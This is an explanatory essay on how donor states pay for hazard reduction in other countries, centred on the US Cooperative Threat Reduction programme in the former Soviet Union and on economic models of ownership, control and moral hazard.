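# Paying for safety in other jurisdictions: donor-funded risk reduction and disputes over who decides

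## Why a state pays for safety in another country

Safety assistance is money, equipment, expertise or access that one party gives to reduce a hazard that another party controls. The donor is usually a government, but can also be a company, foundation or international fund. The recipient is the state or organisation that controls the hazard, such as a store of nuclear warheads, an ageing reactor or a laboratory that keeps dangerous pathogens. Donors have a selfish motive that is missing from most famine relief or road building, because some of the harm will affect the donor if the recipient's guards or engineers fail.

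A donor state has money and often better technology, but no legal authority over the foreign site. It can bargain, threaten sanctions or, at the extreme, use force, though force is poorly suited to the task. During the Syrian civil war, the US government made plans to secure Syria's chemical weapons in case the regime lost control of them. Officials thought this would be extremely difficult and would probably require ground troops, according to *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The Service adds that threat reduction programmes cannot work without the host country's agreement. The donor therefore offers to pay for the work and asks for the host's consent.

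After the recipient accepts, the two sides still have to settle who decides what. A decision right is the authority to settle a particular question, and five questions recur: what the work is, who supplies the equipment and labour (and so earns the contracts), who may inspect, who pays if the work injures someone or destroys property, and who may stop the work. A donor can hold some of these rights without holding them all. For example, it may choose every contractor but have no right to look inside the building that houses its equipment.

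The best-documented case is probably Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR), the US programme to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union and later elsewhere.

### The coup and the Nunn-Lugar law

On 19 August 1991 Soviet hardliners launched a coup in Moscow, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev at a government compound in Crimea and disabled the unit from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The coup collapsed within days, but Soviet republics then began to declare independence, and the country that was breaking up had some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. *25 Years of Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Budjeryn, Saradzhyan and Tobey, 2017) describes how quickly some American politicians came to see this as their own problem. Les Aspin, who chaired the Armed Services Committee of the House of Representatives, wrote in September that many of the steps needed to reduce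 the nuclear risk "must be taken within the Soviet Union itself", where the United States had no authority.

Soviet officials disagreed about whether they wanted help. Viktor Mikhailov, a deputy minister of atomic power, came to Washington in October, said new storage for 15,000 retired warheads would cost $2 billion, and urged Congress to fund a $400 million effort. A month later Sergei Zelentsov, chief engineer of the defence ministry directorate in charge of warhead security, met American negotiators. According to Budjeryn and colleagues, he did not share the Americans' urgency or their belief that his country needed US assistance.

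Congress was also hard to persuade. In mid-November, opposition to aid for the Soviet Union forced Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat, to withdraw the bill he and Aspin had prepared. He then recruited Richard Lugar, a Republican, and the Senate passed their version later that month by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

The sum was a ceiling on transfers, not new money. The U.S. Congress, in *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), let the President move up to $400 million out of funds that the Department of Defense (the Pentagon) already had. Legislators named three dangers:

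- that nuclear weapons would end up in unsafe or destabilising hands as the union broke up;
- that someone would seize, steal, sell or use them;
- that weapons, parts or know-how would leave Soviet territory and spread.

They limited the programme to destroying weapons, moving, storing and guarding them before destruction, and establishing safeguards against proliferation. They also declared the work in the national security interest of the United States and set six conditions on the recipient's conduct.

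Joseph Biden, then a senator, appealed to national interest in defending American spending to guard and scrap Soviet weapons, saying that the United States would be "assisting ourselves", as the Congressional Research Service recounts in *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (2012). Opponents called the money foreign aid and wanted it for American forces. Some also argued that the Soviet Union could spend what it saved on new weapons. That objection holds only to the extent that the recipient would otherwise have paid for the work itself. It looks weak for the early years because, in the Congressional Research Service's later judgement, Russia in 1992 had neither the money nor the political will to secure its arsenal alone. The objection looks much stronger by 2012, when Russia could afford many of the projects itself.

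### What the money paid for

Congress appropriated $4.7 billion for the Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program for fiscal years 1992 to 2002, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's report *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002). The department used the money in Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Russia, Ukraine and Uzbekistan.

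Officials sorted the projects under three headings. Destruction and dismantlement meant taking apart missiles, launchers and other weapons. Chain of custody meant protecting warheads and nuclear material in transit and storage, with measures such as armoured blankets, better railcars and fences. Demilitarisation included converting arms factories to civilian work. By early January 2002 the Pentagon had paid out about $2.4 billion, a little over half of it for destruction and dismantlement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (2003).

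The gap between $4.7 billion and $2.4 billion comes partly from the way the money moved. The Pentagon first had to notify Congress at least 15 days before committing funds to a project. The two governments then had to finish an agreement on the details before officials could set money aside and hire contractors. Officials paid the contractors, mostly American firms, as the work progressed, often over several years. The Pentagon spent little of its $400 million in the first year, though many in Congress had expected American officials to fly out and quickly make the weapons safe.

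CTR was only part of the effort. From fiscal year 1997 the Departments of Energy and State ran their own programmes with their own budgets. According to the Congressional Research Service, they and the Department of Defense had together received over $13 billion for this work by 2012.

### Two layers of agreement

Before the United States could spend anything in a former Soviet state, it needed an umbrella agreement with that state, a treaty between the two governments that sets the legal terms for all the projects in a programme. Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, concluded theirs at a summit in Washington in June 1992. Under it, the Pentagon signed implementing agreements with whichever Russian body was responsible for the work. Each implementing agreement specifies one area of work and its funding.

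An early agreement dealt with chemical weapons. *Letter Dated 3 August 1992 from the Representative of the United States* (Ledogar, 1992) conveyed its text to the Conference on Disarmament, the multilateral negotiating forum in Geneva. The table compares it with the umbrella agreement, whose text is in *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992); SSD means "safe, secure, dismantlement".

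| Question | Umbrella agreement, 17 June 1992 | Chemical weapons agreement, 30 July 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the work? | Broad aims only; implementing agreements describe the activities and their sequence | Up to $25 million of US help, including a plan for destroying the weapons, detection and alarm systems, and training |
| Who supplies it? | Each side awards its contracts under its own laws | The Pentagon fixes the quantity and specifications of the detection equipment, after consulting the Russian committee in charge |
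| Who inspects? | US representatives may examine how Russia uses the aid, "if possible" on site, and see the records, under procedures still to be agreed | The same right, on 30 days' notice and at most three times a year, plus visits to places where US contractors are working |
| Who pays for damage? | Russia, for most claims other than contractual ones | The Pentagon takes no responsibility for misuse or failure of what it supplies |
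| Who may stop? | Either side, on 90 days' notice; US work also depends on Congress voting the funds | Either side, on 90 days' notice; otherwise it lasts as long as the umbrella agreement |

The inspection dispute shows how each implementing agreement in effect gave the recipient a second chance to bargain over a right it had already granted. Russia accepted a broad right of inspection in principle in the umbrella agreement, and the limits came later, one area of work at a time. Steensma (2003), in *U.S.-Russian Cooperative Threat Reduction and Non-Proliferation Programs*, told a congressional committee that the missile agreement also required 30 days' written notice and allowed three examinations a year, at no more than two sites at once.

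This arrangement let the two governments settle taxes, visas and legal claims once, then add money to a project by amending its implementing agreement, which they generally did every year. They could also change partner agencies. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General notes that the Russian side of the missile elimination agreement passed from a defence industry committee to the Ministry of Economics in 1998 and to the space agency in 2000.

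The drawback is that everything depended on one treaty, the umbrella agreement of 1992. A separate agreement on protecting nuclear material, whose text appears in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), was also "subject to and governed by" that treaty. If the treaty lapsed, it would disrupt more than the work on missiles.

### From 1993 to the end of work in Russia

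The Congressional Research Service and the Inspector General between them supply most of the later dates.

- **1993:** The Pentagon began to use the name Cooperative Threat Reduction.
- **October 1998:** A new Pentagon body, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), took over the running of the programme.
- **June 1999:** The two governments extended the umbrella agreement for seven years. It eventually ran until 2013.
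- **2004:** The United States used CTR money outside the former Soviet Union for the first time, to help Albania eliminate chemical weapons.
- **February 2005:** Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin, meeting in Bratislava, agreed to speed up security work at Russian nuclear sites.
- **June 2013:** The umbrella agreement expired. A narrower arrangement replaced it, without Russia's Ministry of Defence, and joint work on dismantling missiles and guarding warheads ended.
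- **Late 2014:** Russia told the United States that it would accept no more help in securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium.

### What the official counts measure

By the time the umbrella agreement ran out, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had no nuclear weapons left. The final edition of DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), with figures to 31 May 2013, gives these totals among others:

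| Item | Stock around 1994 | Eliminated or completed | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missiles destroyed | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Submarine-launched missiles eliminated | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Ballistic missile submarines destroyed | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Bombers eliminated | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Chemical agent destroyed (tonnes) | 39,986 | 4,128 | 5,477 |
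| Warhead storage sites with better security | not given | 24 | 24 |

The Energy Department worked at many more places. Its nuclear security agency, NNSA (2007), claimed "hundreds of sites and facilities". In the foreword to Budjeryn and colleagues' timeline, William Tobey, who ran the agency's nonproliferation work at the time, later described work at nearly 150 sites in Russia and in dozens of other countries. The two claims need not conflict, since one site can hold several facilities and the total depends on which are counted.

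The missile and submarine figures are good evidence of what they measure, since a destroyed missile cannot be fired or stolen. The percentages are less reliable because they also change when the target changes. The January 2013 edition of DTRA's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* shows that the agency had destroyed 910 intercontinental missiles, 87.4 per cent of its goal. Four months later it had destroyed 16 more, but the percentage had fallen to 71.9 because the goal had risen from 1,041 to 1,288. The May scorecard also shows that 75.4 per cent of the target for chemical agent had been destroyed, but this amount was only about a tenth of the original stock.

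The totals also don't show how many of these weapons would have been eliminated without American money. The START I arms treaty already covered many of the dismantled launchers, so the money may have sped up some cuts more than it caused them. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2003 that some members of Congress thought the Clinton administration's claims of success were exaggerated. The first line of the scorecard counts warheads that were "deactivated", which doesn't mean they were dismantled.

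Congress's auditors at GAO asked early on for a firmer link between spending and results. Their report *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1994) urged the Pentagon to rank its aims and evaluate its projects. It also suggested that Congress demand an explanation of how a planned storage facility for nuclear material would directly affect the dismantling of Russian warheads. The Pentagon produced a plan the next year, but GAO lists the suggestion to Congress as never implemented. The scorecard omits failures, although two failed projects in Russia cost the programme almost $200 million, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005).

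Counts of secured sites are the hardest measure to translate into risk. The score of 24 out of 24 means that the Pentagon finished the sites on its list. Russia had been reluctant to reveal how many sites needed work, and the United States gave no help at operational sites, where warheads sat with active forces, according to the Congressional Research Service. A site also counts as finished when the contractors leave, although security decays over time. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told The Foreign Service Journal in 2007 that the United States would lose its large investment if recipients did not keep up the staff, money and incentives after the aid ended.

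Seizures of stolen material offer a rough outside check on the programme. In his foreword, Tobey counts about two dozen cases over as many years in which authorities seized weapons-grade material outside proper control. Each case proves that security failed somewhere, but the total is weak evidence of whether the programme made theft rarer, because better policing would also raise it, and undetected thefts are missing from it.

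## How control over decisions affects whether a deal is possible

An example with invented numbers shows how terms such as Russia's limits on American inspections can decide whether the work happens at all.

Suppose it costs 50 to secure a store of dangerous material. The work is worth 60 to the donor and 30 to the recipient. Their combined value of 90 exceeds the cost, but the recipient would lose 20 by paying alone, so it leaves the store unsecured. The donor offers to pay the whole bill. The probability of completion is 0.5 if the recipient controls the spending, and 0.9 if the donor chooses the contractors and inspects their work. When the project fails, the recipient keeps the 50 for other uses.

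The recipient also loses some secrecy, standing or freedom of action by accepting the donor's controls. This loss is the sovereignty cost, S.

| | Recipient controls the spending | Donor controls the spending |
|---|---|---|
| Donor expects | 0.5 × 60 − 50 = −20 | 0.9 × 60 − 50 = 4 |
| Recipient expects | 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 50 = 40 | 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 50 − S = 32 − S |
| Both together | 20 | 36 − S |

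The donor will not pay without control, because it would lose 20 on average. With control it gains 4. The recipient accepts donor control only if S is 32 or less. At S = 34, the recipient expects to lose 2, although the two sides together would gain 2. The donor can make the deal acceptable by adding a side payment of between 2 and 4 to the project's cost, which leaves neither side worse off. At S = 36 the donor has to give up its entire gain, and above 36 no deal is possible if the donor bears the whole cost.

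If the recipient can put in 20 of its own money, the donor pays only 30 and breaks even without any control (0.5 × 60 − 30 = 0), while the recipient still comes out 20 ahead. A recipient with cash can therefore avoid the donor's controls by paying part of the cost, but Russia in 1992 did not have the money to do this.

The two sides can also divide control into parts. Suppose full control would cost the recipient 40, mostly because inspectors would enter a secret building. If the donor gives up the right to enter that building, the probability of completion falls to 0.85 and the sovereignty cost falls to 25. The donor now expects 0.85 × 60 − 50 = 1, and the recipient expects 0.85 × 30 + 0.15 × 50 − 25 = 8. Both gain from a deal that was impossible before. The donor cannot give up much more control, because if it pays for everything, it needs a probability of completion of at least five in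 six to break even.

In a real negotiation, only the recipient knows S, and it has a reason to exaggerate because a higher figure may bring a side payment. The donor's figure of 60 is a guess, since it depends on a disaster that may never happen.

### Why a contract leaves questions open

Unlike in the example, the parties can rarely list the donor's controls in advance, because work on an old reactor or a warhead store raises questions that nobody foresaw. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, built a theory of the firm around this problem. They separated specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything the contract omits. They defined owning an asset as holding the residual rights over it.

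Grossman and Hart's simplest example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't provide for a second print run, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print one. Grossman and Hart assume that the two will bargain and agree on a second run if it is worthwhile. But if the printer owns the press, he can refuse, so he gets a larger share of the profit than he would if the publisher owned it.

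Control over later decisions affects how much each side invests in the relationship before they know which questions will arise. These are investments, such as planning or training, that would be worth less elsewhere. Each side invests too little if it expects the other to get much of the return. Transferring ownership doesn't solve this, because one side loses the control the other gains. Grossman and Hart conclude that one firm should buy another when gaining control raises the productivity of the buyer's management by more than losing control lowers the productivity of the seller's.

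They add that an owner cannot promise to intervene only when it would be useful, because nobody can specify the residual rights in advance. For safety assistance, this suggests that an open-ended grant of authority will reduce the recipient's sovereignty more than a list of permitted actions would, even if the donor never uses the extra powers. One side does not have to hold all the control, however. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, writes that residual control has a best allocation, like any other good, and that splitting it among several owners is sometimes more efficient.

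### Who should own a shared benefit

A state downwind of a reactor benefits from better safety whether or not it took part in the repairs, unlike a printer, who loses the profit from a book if he drops out of the project. Economists call such a benefit a public good because one party's enjoyment doesn't reduce the other's and neither can exclude the other. Besley and Ghatak (2001) found in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* that this changes who should be the owner.

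In one example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity, which has money but cannot do the work. No contract can specify the quality of the school, so the two bargain after the government has paid for the improvement.

- **If the government owns the school,** it will complete the improvement even if the talks fail, because its 2 is already gone and it still gains 1. The charity then gets its 5 for nothing and has no reason to pay. The government foresees this and doesn't invest.
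- **If the charity owns the school,** neither side gets anything unless they agree, since the charity needs the government to finish the job. They split the total value of 6 equally. The government receives 3, which covers its cost of 2, so it invests.

The general result is that the party that values the project more should own it, even if the other party does all the investing. In the model, b is the benefit when the two cooperate, and B is the benefit when they fall out and the owner carries on alone. The government values each unit of benefit at θg and the charity at θn. Before subtracting its own investment, the government receives

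½ [(θn + θg) b + (θg − θn) B].

Ownership matters only through its effect on B. If the charity cares more than the government does, θg − θn is negative, so the government loses whenever its own investment raises B. That loss is smaller when the charity is the owner, because without the government's help the charity could make less use of the government's work.

Besley and Ghatak apply the same reasoning to two localities beside a lake and conclude that the one that suffers more from dirty water should have jurisdiction over it. In the example at the start of this section, the donor values the work at 60 and the recipient at 30, which suggests that the donor should own it. But Besley and Ghatak also show that joint ownership can do better when the party that values the work less makes a much more important contribution. Their result can also fail when the two sides disagree strongly about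 the design. This seriously limits how well it applies to reactor aid, where donors often wanted to close plants that recipients wanted to keep.

Other economists have tested how much Besley and Ghatak's result depends on how the parties bargain. Schmitz, in *Incomplete Contracts and Optimal Ownership of Public Goods*, shows that it relies on an equal split of the gains. With other divisions of bargaining power, either party can be the right owner, whatever their valuations. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered* finds that the result still holds under one alternative bargaining rule. *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, a later paper than Besley and Ghatak's, finds that the best owner also depends on the technology when there is friction in bargaining. *Maintenance Costs, Outside Options and Optimal Ownership of a Public Good* shows that when a project needs upkeep,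 the party that values it less should sometimes own it. Both findings matter for safety assistance, because governments bargain slowly and fences and alarms need maintenance for decades. Besley and Ghatak's result is therefore a weak basis for a general claim that donors should be in charge.

### Formal and real authority

The right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't know enough to use it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over a decision. In their model, a superior (the principal) and a subordinate (the agent) both try to find out which of several projects is best.

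A superior who learns enough chooses the project she prefers. If only the subordinate has learned enough, the superior approves his proposal, because choosing without information could be worse. Suppose the superior becomes informed 20 per cent of the time and the subordinate 80 per cent. The superior then makes the real choice in 20 per cent of cases and the subordinate in 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8), so the subordinate has most of the real authority even though he has no formal authority. In the remaining 16 per cent, neither knows enough to act.

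A donor can pay for a project but leave the recipient in control of whether it succeeds. The Pentagon built a plant to destroy Russian rocket fuel, but Russia kept control of the fuel and used it for space launches.

Closer supervision can make a subordinate work less. In Aghion and Tirole's model, his reward for finding a good project is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that the superior becomes informed and can overrule him. As E rises, he puts in less effort. If the two want very different things, he may also withhold information that would make it easier to overrule him. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from ordinary monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, and more checking improves behaviour. So a donor probably loses little by verifying that contractors have cut up a missile, but it risks more when it overrules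 local engineers about how to protect a site that they know better.

Aghion and Tirole also explain why a superior might give decisions away. If a choice matters a great deal to the subordinate and little to her, handing it over makes him more willing to take part, and she can ask for something in return, such as authority over another question. The donor in the earlier example did this when it gave up access to the secret building. In a halfway arrangement, the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the work later at some loss to herself, so she will do so only when a great deal is at stake.

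### What changes between sovereign states

Grossman and Hart define an owner's rights as all those he has not given away and that the government or someone else has not taken by force. The exception for rights taken by force is usually minor within a country, but it is central to safety assistance because the recipient is often the government. The United States could own every machine at a Russian site and still depend on Russia for visas, electricity and permission to enter. A donor can buy specific rights, but it cannot buy residual control over another state's territory the way one firm can buy another. No court has authority over both states to enforce such a sale, and the 1992 umbrella agreement let either side leave on 90 days' notice.

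Besley and Ghatak's result also holds only if ownership stays with the party that first receives it. In their school example, the charity gets a payoff of 3 as the owner. But once the government has invested, the charity could hand the school back, let the government finish the project and get 5. A government that expects this will not invest. Besley and Ghatak assume that the parties can commit not to make this switch. States find that commitment harder to make, since a new parliament or president can reverse it.

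Grossman and Hart's assumption that both sides know the same facts when they renegotiate is also weak, because Russia was reluctant to tell the United States even how many warhead sites needed work. The models also assume that the parties can freely make side payments, but the Nunn-Lugar law restricted spending to listed purposes, which left American officials little room to buy consent with cash.

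Aghion and Tirole mention a supranational authority and a country as one possible superior and subordinate. Their distinction between formal and real authority probably applies to international politics better than the rest of their model, because it depends on who has the information and doesn't need a court. A well-informed superior's power to overrule the subordinate does not carry over. A donor that disagrees with a sovereign recipient can stop paying, but it usually cannot put its own choice into effect.

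### When help rewards the hazard

So far, the hazard has stayed the same and only the terms of the help have varied. But help can also change how the recipient manages the hazard. Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes less care because another party will bear part of the loss.

In the mildest form, the recipient waits for a donor to fund work it would otherwise have paid for itself. If the project in the original example cost 25 instead of 50, and the recipient could complete it for certain, the recipient would gain 30 − 25 = 5 by paying for the work. If it expects a donor to pay and take control, its expected gain is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 25 − S = 29.5 − S, so it will wait whenever its sovereignty cost, S, is below 24.5. The donor still expects a gain of 0.9 × 60 − 25 = 29 and may count the project as a success, although the work would have happened without the donor's money. A high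 sovereignty cost is useful here because it discourages recipients who could pay for the work themselves from waiting for a donor.

Houskeeper, in *Climate Finance as a Principal-Agent Problem*, finds the same conflict where rich states pay poorer ones to cut emissions. The donor wants its money to replace a polluting investment, such as a gas-fired power station. The recipient does better if the money pays for a wind farm it was going to build anyway, because it can then keep its own funds. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the aid. Houskeeper tested the argument on projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, which the Kyoto Protocol set up to let donors earn carbon credits from projects abroad. The money seemed to do little to get more green power stations built, and the evidence on emissions was mixed. Some other results were puzzling, so the findings only partly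 support the theory.

A safety project can make a hazard more valuable to its owner. *The Limits of Conditionality* (Van Oudenaren, 2001) describes this at Kozloduy, a Bulgarian nuclear plant with four first-generation Soviet reactors that Western experts considered high-risk. In 1993 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development gave 24 million ECU (the European Community's unit of account before the euro) for short-term safety upgrades, and Bulgaria promised to close all four reactors by the end of 1998. According to the state company that ran the plant, the upgrades cost 125.1 million ECU, of which it paid 57.8 million itself. As its spending grew, the company became less willing to close the reactors and lose its investment. By mid-1995 Bulgarian officials claimed that two of them could run until 2004 and the other two until at least 2010.

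The donors' money had helped make old reactors worth keeping, but the aid did not necessarily increase the danger. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found significant improvements in how Bulgaria ran and maintained the four units, though safety still fell short of international norms. Each year of operation was therefore probably safer, but the reactors would run for more years. Van Oudenaren also attributes part of the change to the election of a different government in December 1994.

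A state might create or exaggerate a danger in order to be paid for removing it. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2011) studies bargaining between a state that may want nuclear weapons and a rival that can either pay it or force it to disarm. Only the first state knows whether it is "normal", with little to gain from the weapons, or "motivated", with a strong desire for them. Benson and Wen find that payments can work in some circumstances. But because the rival can't tell which type it faces, a state with little interest in the bomb is tempted to seem determined to build one, since it may then get a better offer.

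The moral hazard objection has little force against Nunn-Lugar. The first $400 million came to about $15,000 for each of the 27,000 Soviet weapons, which is too little to give any government a reason to build a warhead. Moral hazard is a greater worry when a hazard is cheap to create or prolong and the recipient can count on being paid.

### Whether to help a new nuclear state

Safety aid to a state that has defied the rules against nuclear weapons, such as help with locks, storage and command systems, could prevent an accidental explosion, but it could also lead other governments to expect help if they build a bomb. Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, start from the danger that the international regime, by denying such states critical materials, makes those that go ahead more likely to build unsafe arsenals.

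They give the United States three options. It can condemn the programme and hope that the state will give up its weapons, attack before the state joins the nuclear club, or accept that prevention has failed and help to make the arsenal safe. The right choice depends on three factors:

- **American preferences.** A "purist" gives priority to stopping the spread of weapons, while a "pragmatist" is more willing to manage it.
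- **The type of state.** It may be large or small, friendly or hostile, and more or less willing to take risks.
- **The stage of the programme.** Feaver and Niou distinguish the period before the state has a weapon, the period between building and deploying it, the deployment phase and full deployment.

The moral hazard argument depends on how far a state's weapons program has advanced, because an early offer of safety help may remove a reason to stop. Once the state has fully deployed its weapons, refusing help can no longer prevent that and does not reduce the risk of an accident. Refusing may still discourage other states from developing weapons, so whether to help remains unsettled even then.

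Feaver and Niou model relations between the United States and a small enemy, such as North Korea, as a signalling game, in which each side is unsure what kind of opponent it faces and tries to influence the other's beliefs. North Korea prefers the outcome in which the United States never attacks, whatever type of opponent the United States is. The United States prefers the one in which North Korea never deploys weapons, whatever type North Korea is. An offer of safety help is also a signal, because North Korea may infer from it that an attack is unlikely. The models show which choices follow from given preferences, but they don't measure how often assistance has encouraged a state to build weapons.

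### Concern, contracting and capacity

Paying and taking control is only one way to make a deal possible. *Institutions for Environmental Aid* (Keohane and Levy, 1996) collects studies of how rich countries pay for environmental protection in poorer ones, including through the funds for the ozone layer and for Eastern European reforms. The book examines whether international institutions increase concern about a problem, improve the conditions for making and keeping agreements, and build the recipient's capacity to act.

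Each of these corresponds to a number in the first example. Greater concern raises the value the recipient places on the project, which is 30, and above 50 the recipient would pay for it alone. Better contracting, such as an inspector whom both sides trust, could raise the probability of completion for the same loss of sovereignty. Greater capacity raises the recipient's 0.5 probability of completing the project by itself, provided that it fails because it lacks skill and not because it prefers to spend the money elsewhere. If that probability reached five in six, the donor could pay the full cost and ask for no control.

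The studies found some evidence that institutions succeed by these standards, but conflicts of interest within and between states often severely weakened them. The successful cases had both favourable interests and creative, dedicated leadership. Keohane's *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Institutions* also describes aid transfers as a way both to improve the environment directly and to strengthen the recipient's policies through the promise of money.

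Recipients may resist even help with building capacity. In *Principles or Principals?*, Marcoux, Peeters and Tierney (2011) studied the Global Environment Facility, a fund that donor governments designed in the early 1990s to help developing countries with problems such as climate change and species loss. They note that donors were sometimes keener than recipients to build this capacity. When payment depends on reform, recipients may also choose targets that are easy to meet on paper, as Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2013) argue about environmental projects supported by the World Bank.

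## How donors control the spending

Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, the Pentagon mostly bought things for Russia instead of sending it cash. It chose the equipment, hired its own contractors, approved projects one at a time and sent inspectors to check how Russia used what it received. Even so, by 2003 it had lost almost $200 million on two Russian plants, one for converting rocket fuel that never processed any and another for burning rocket motors that was never built.

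### Equipment instead of cash

According to GAO, the programme's in-kind assistance in 1992 consisted mainly of goods such as cranes, cutting tools and vehicles. Later it moved towards services, such as hiring contractors to help take missiles apart. In-kind aid can't be spent like cash, which removes the easiest kinds of theft and diversion, but the recipient can still put the equipment to some other use. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General reported that two American inspections in the 1990s found Russia had wrongly filled some US-supplied containers with mélange, an oxidiser for tactical missiles.

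The donor also risks buying the wrong amount. The Pentagon bought 33,293 containers for nuclear material that Russia was to keep in a new store at Mayak. Congress then limited the store to one of its two planned wings. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003), 6,240 containers made for the second wing were put in storage in Barstow, California, and another 597 were obsolete or had not survived testing. At the average price, the unused containers cost about $14 million.

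### American contractors under American rules

GAO reported in 2005 that the programme provided most of its aid through contracts with American firms, but gave no percentage. From 2001, five large companies, including Bechtel and Raytheon, ran most projects with teams of subcontractors. For the rocket motor plant, the entire $99.7 million went through contracts with Versar, Bechtel, Lockheed Martin and Lockheed Martin's successor, EnergoTech, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003). Some of that money may then have gone to Russian subcontractors.

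Russia's Foreign Ministry said the programme had sent Russia about $5 billion in American money, von Twickel (2012) reported, but much of that money probably went to American companies first.

A donor that hires its own contractors can apply its own law to them. American procurement rules required a written plan for any purchase of services worth $30 million or more in total, or $15 million in a single year. The plan had to describe the risks, set dates for decisions and propose solutions to environmental problems. These rules guard against careless buying, but following them takes time. The Pentagon told Russia in March 1994 that it would invite bids for the fuel plant, and signed the contract in April 1995. The rules also work only if officials follow them. When auditors asked for the plan for the rocket motor plant, neither the project manager nor the contract specialist could find it.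 The previous project manager had kept his files on a laptop, and someone had erased them.

By 2012 Russian officials were saying they disliked the programme because it reduced their country to an aid recipient.

### Approval project by project

The steps before each project, from notifying Congress to signing an agreement with the responsible Russian agency, gave the Pentagon several chances to refuse a bad project. The Congressional Research Service thought this complex process had contributed to the programme's delays.

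Each new signature also gave the recipient a chance to delay the work. Russia took more than 18 months to sign an agreement on moving and guarding nuclear weapons because it did not want to reveal the location of storage sites it planned to close. In 2004 Kazakhstan took more than six months to sign a routine annual amendment, which delayed better protection for the dangerous pathogens in its laboratories.

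Congress also prohibited spending on the conversion of arms factories, environmental restoration, housing for retired officers and, from fiscal year 2000, the elimination of conventional weapons. Limits like these keep the money on the danger that concerns the donor, but the recipient may see the job differently. Russia wanted to dispose of 123,000 tonnes of missile oxidiser, of which 80,000 were mélange. In February 2002 the Pentagon dropped mélange from its plans because it was not an oxidiser for strategic missiles. Russia had intended to dispose of all its oxidiser together, and replied that it would now pay for the whole job alone.

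### Audits and examinations

The missile agreement allowed the Pentagon a few visits a year to check what became of its equipment, but the inspectors checked very little. A former member of the inspection team told the Inspector General's auditors that he and his colleagues compared the serial numbers on fuel containers with a list and noted each container's location and condition. They had neither the equipment nor the training to open a container safely, so the Russian officials accompanying them told them what was inside. They had no right to see railway records, which could have shown whether the containers were going to space launch sites.

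From June 1999 to August 2002, the Pentagon did not carry out even these examinations. When the two governments renewed the umbrella agreement, they agreed to negotiate new procedures, but the Pentagon's policy office made no arrangements to discuss them until July 2002. The United States therefore shares the blame with Russia for weak inspection.

### The rocket fuel plant

Russia had to drain its liquid-fuelled missiles before it could scrap them, and in 1993 its officials said their storage tanks were full. They asked for help with 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic rocket fuel, and with the oxidiser. In an August 1993 agreement, the Pentagon offered eight transportable incinerators and 220 tanker railcars, with which Russia would have burned the fuel itself.

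A month later, another part of the US government signed an agreement with Russia that gave the fuel, heptyl, a second use. The agreement let Russia sell up to 20 launches of major payloads to foreign customers by the end of 2000, and Russia's Proton rocket burns more than 170 tonnes of heptyl on each flight.

According to GAO, Russian officials had already warned the Pentagon in December 1992 that they planned to use some of the missile fuel for space launches, though they put the amount at only 3,000 tonnes. Pentagon officials later told GAO that they remembered the Russians saying the commercial space programme could not use the fuel. GAO's account is probably more reliable because it gives a date and a quantity.

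In the spring of 1994 the Pentagon dropped the incinerators and took on a much larger role. It would hire a company to dispose of the fuel and would supply containers, flatbed railcars and cranes to move it. Thiokol, an American firm, won the contract for a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that would convert the fuel into a commercial product. The Pentagon later added equipment and infrastructure that Russia had at first agreed to finance. In 1999 it hired Bechtel to design a second plant, for the oxidiser.

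Meanwhile Russia had stopped making new heptyl. In 1995 it adapted a factory at Salavat to regenerate the fuel from old missiles, and the next year officials decided to use this fuel for commercial launches. The Ministry of Defence, which owned the fuel, sold it to the company that built the Proton. The ministry also kept asking the Russian space agency when the American plant would be ready, which led the agency's project manager to believe that Russia still needed the plant. He said he learned in late December 2001 that it did not.

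American officials first heard of the problem in informal talks in January 2002. On 13 February the head of the CTR directorate telephoned the space agency. A Russian official there confirmed that the fuel had gone to the Proton programme and to missile tests, and said the tanks were almost empty. The plant was nearly complete, and the contractor was due to start running it in July.

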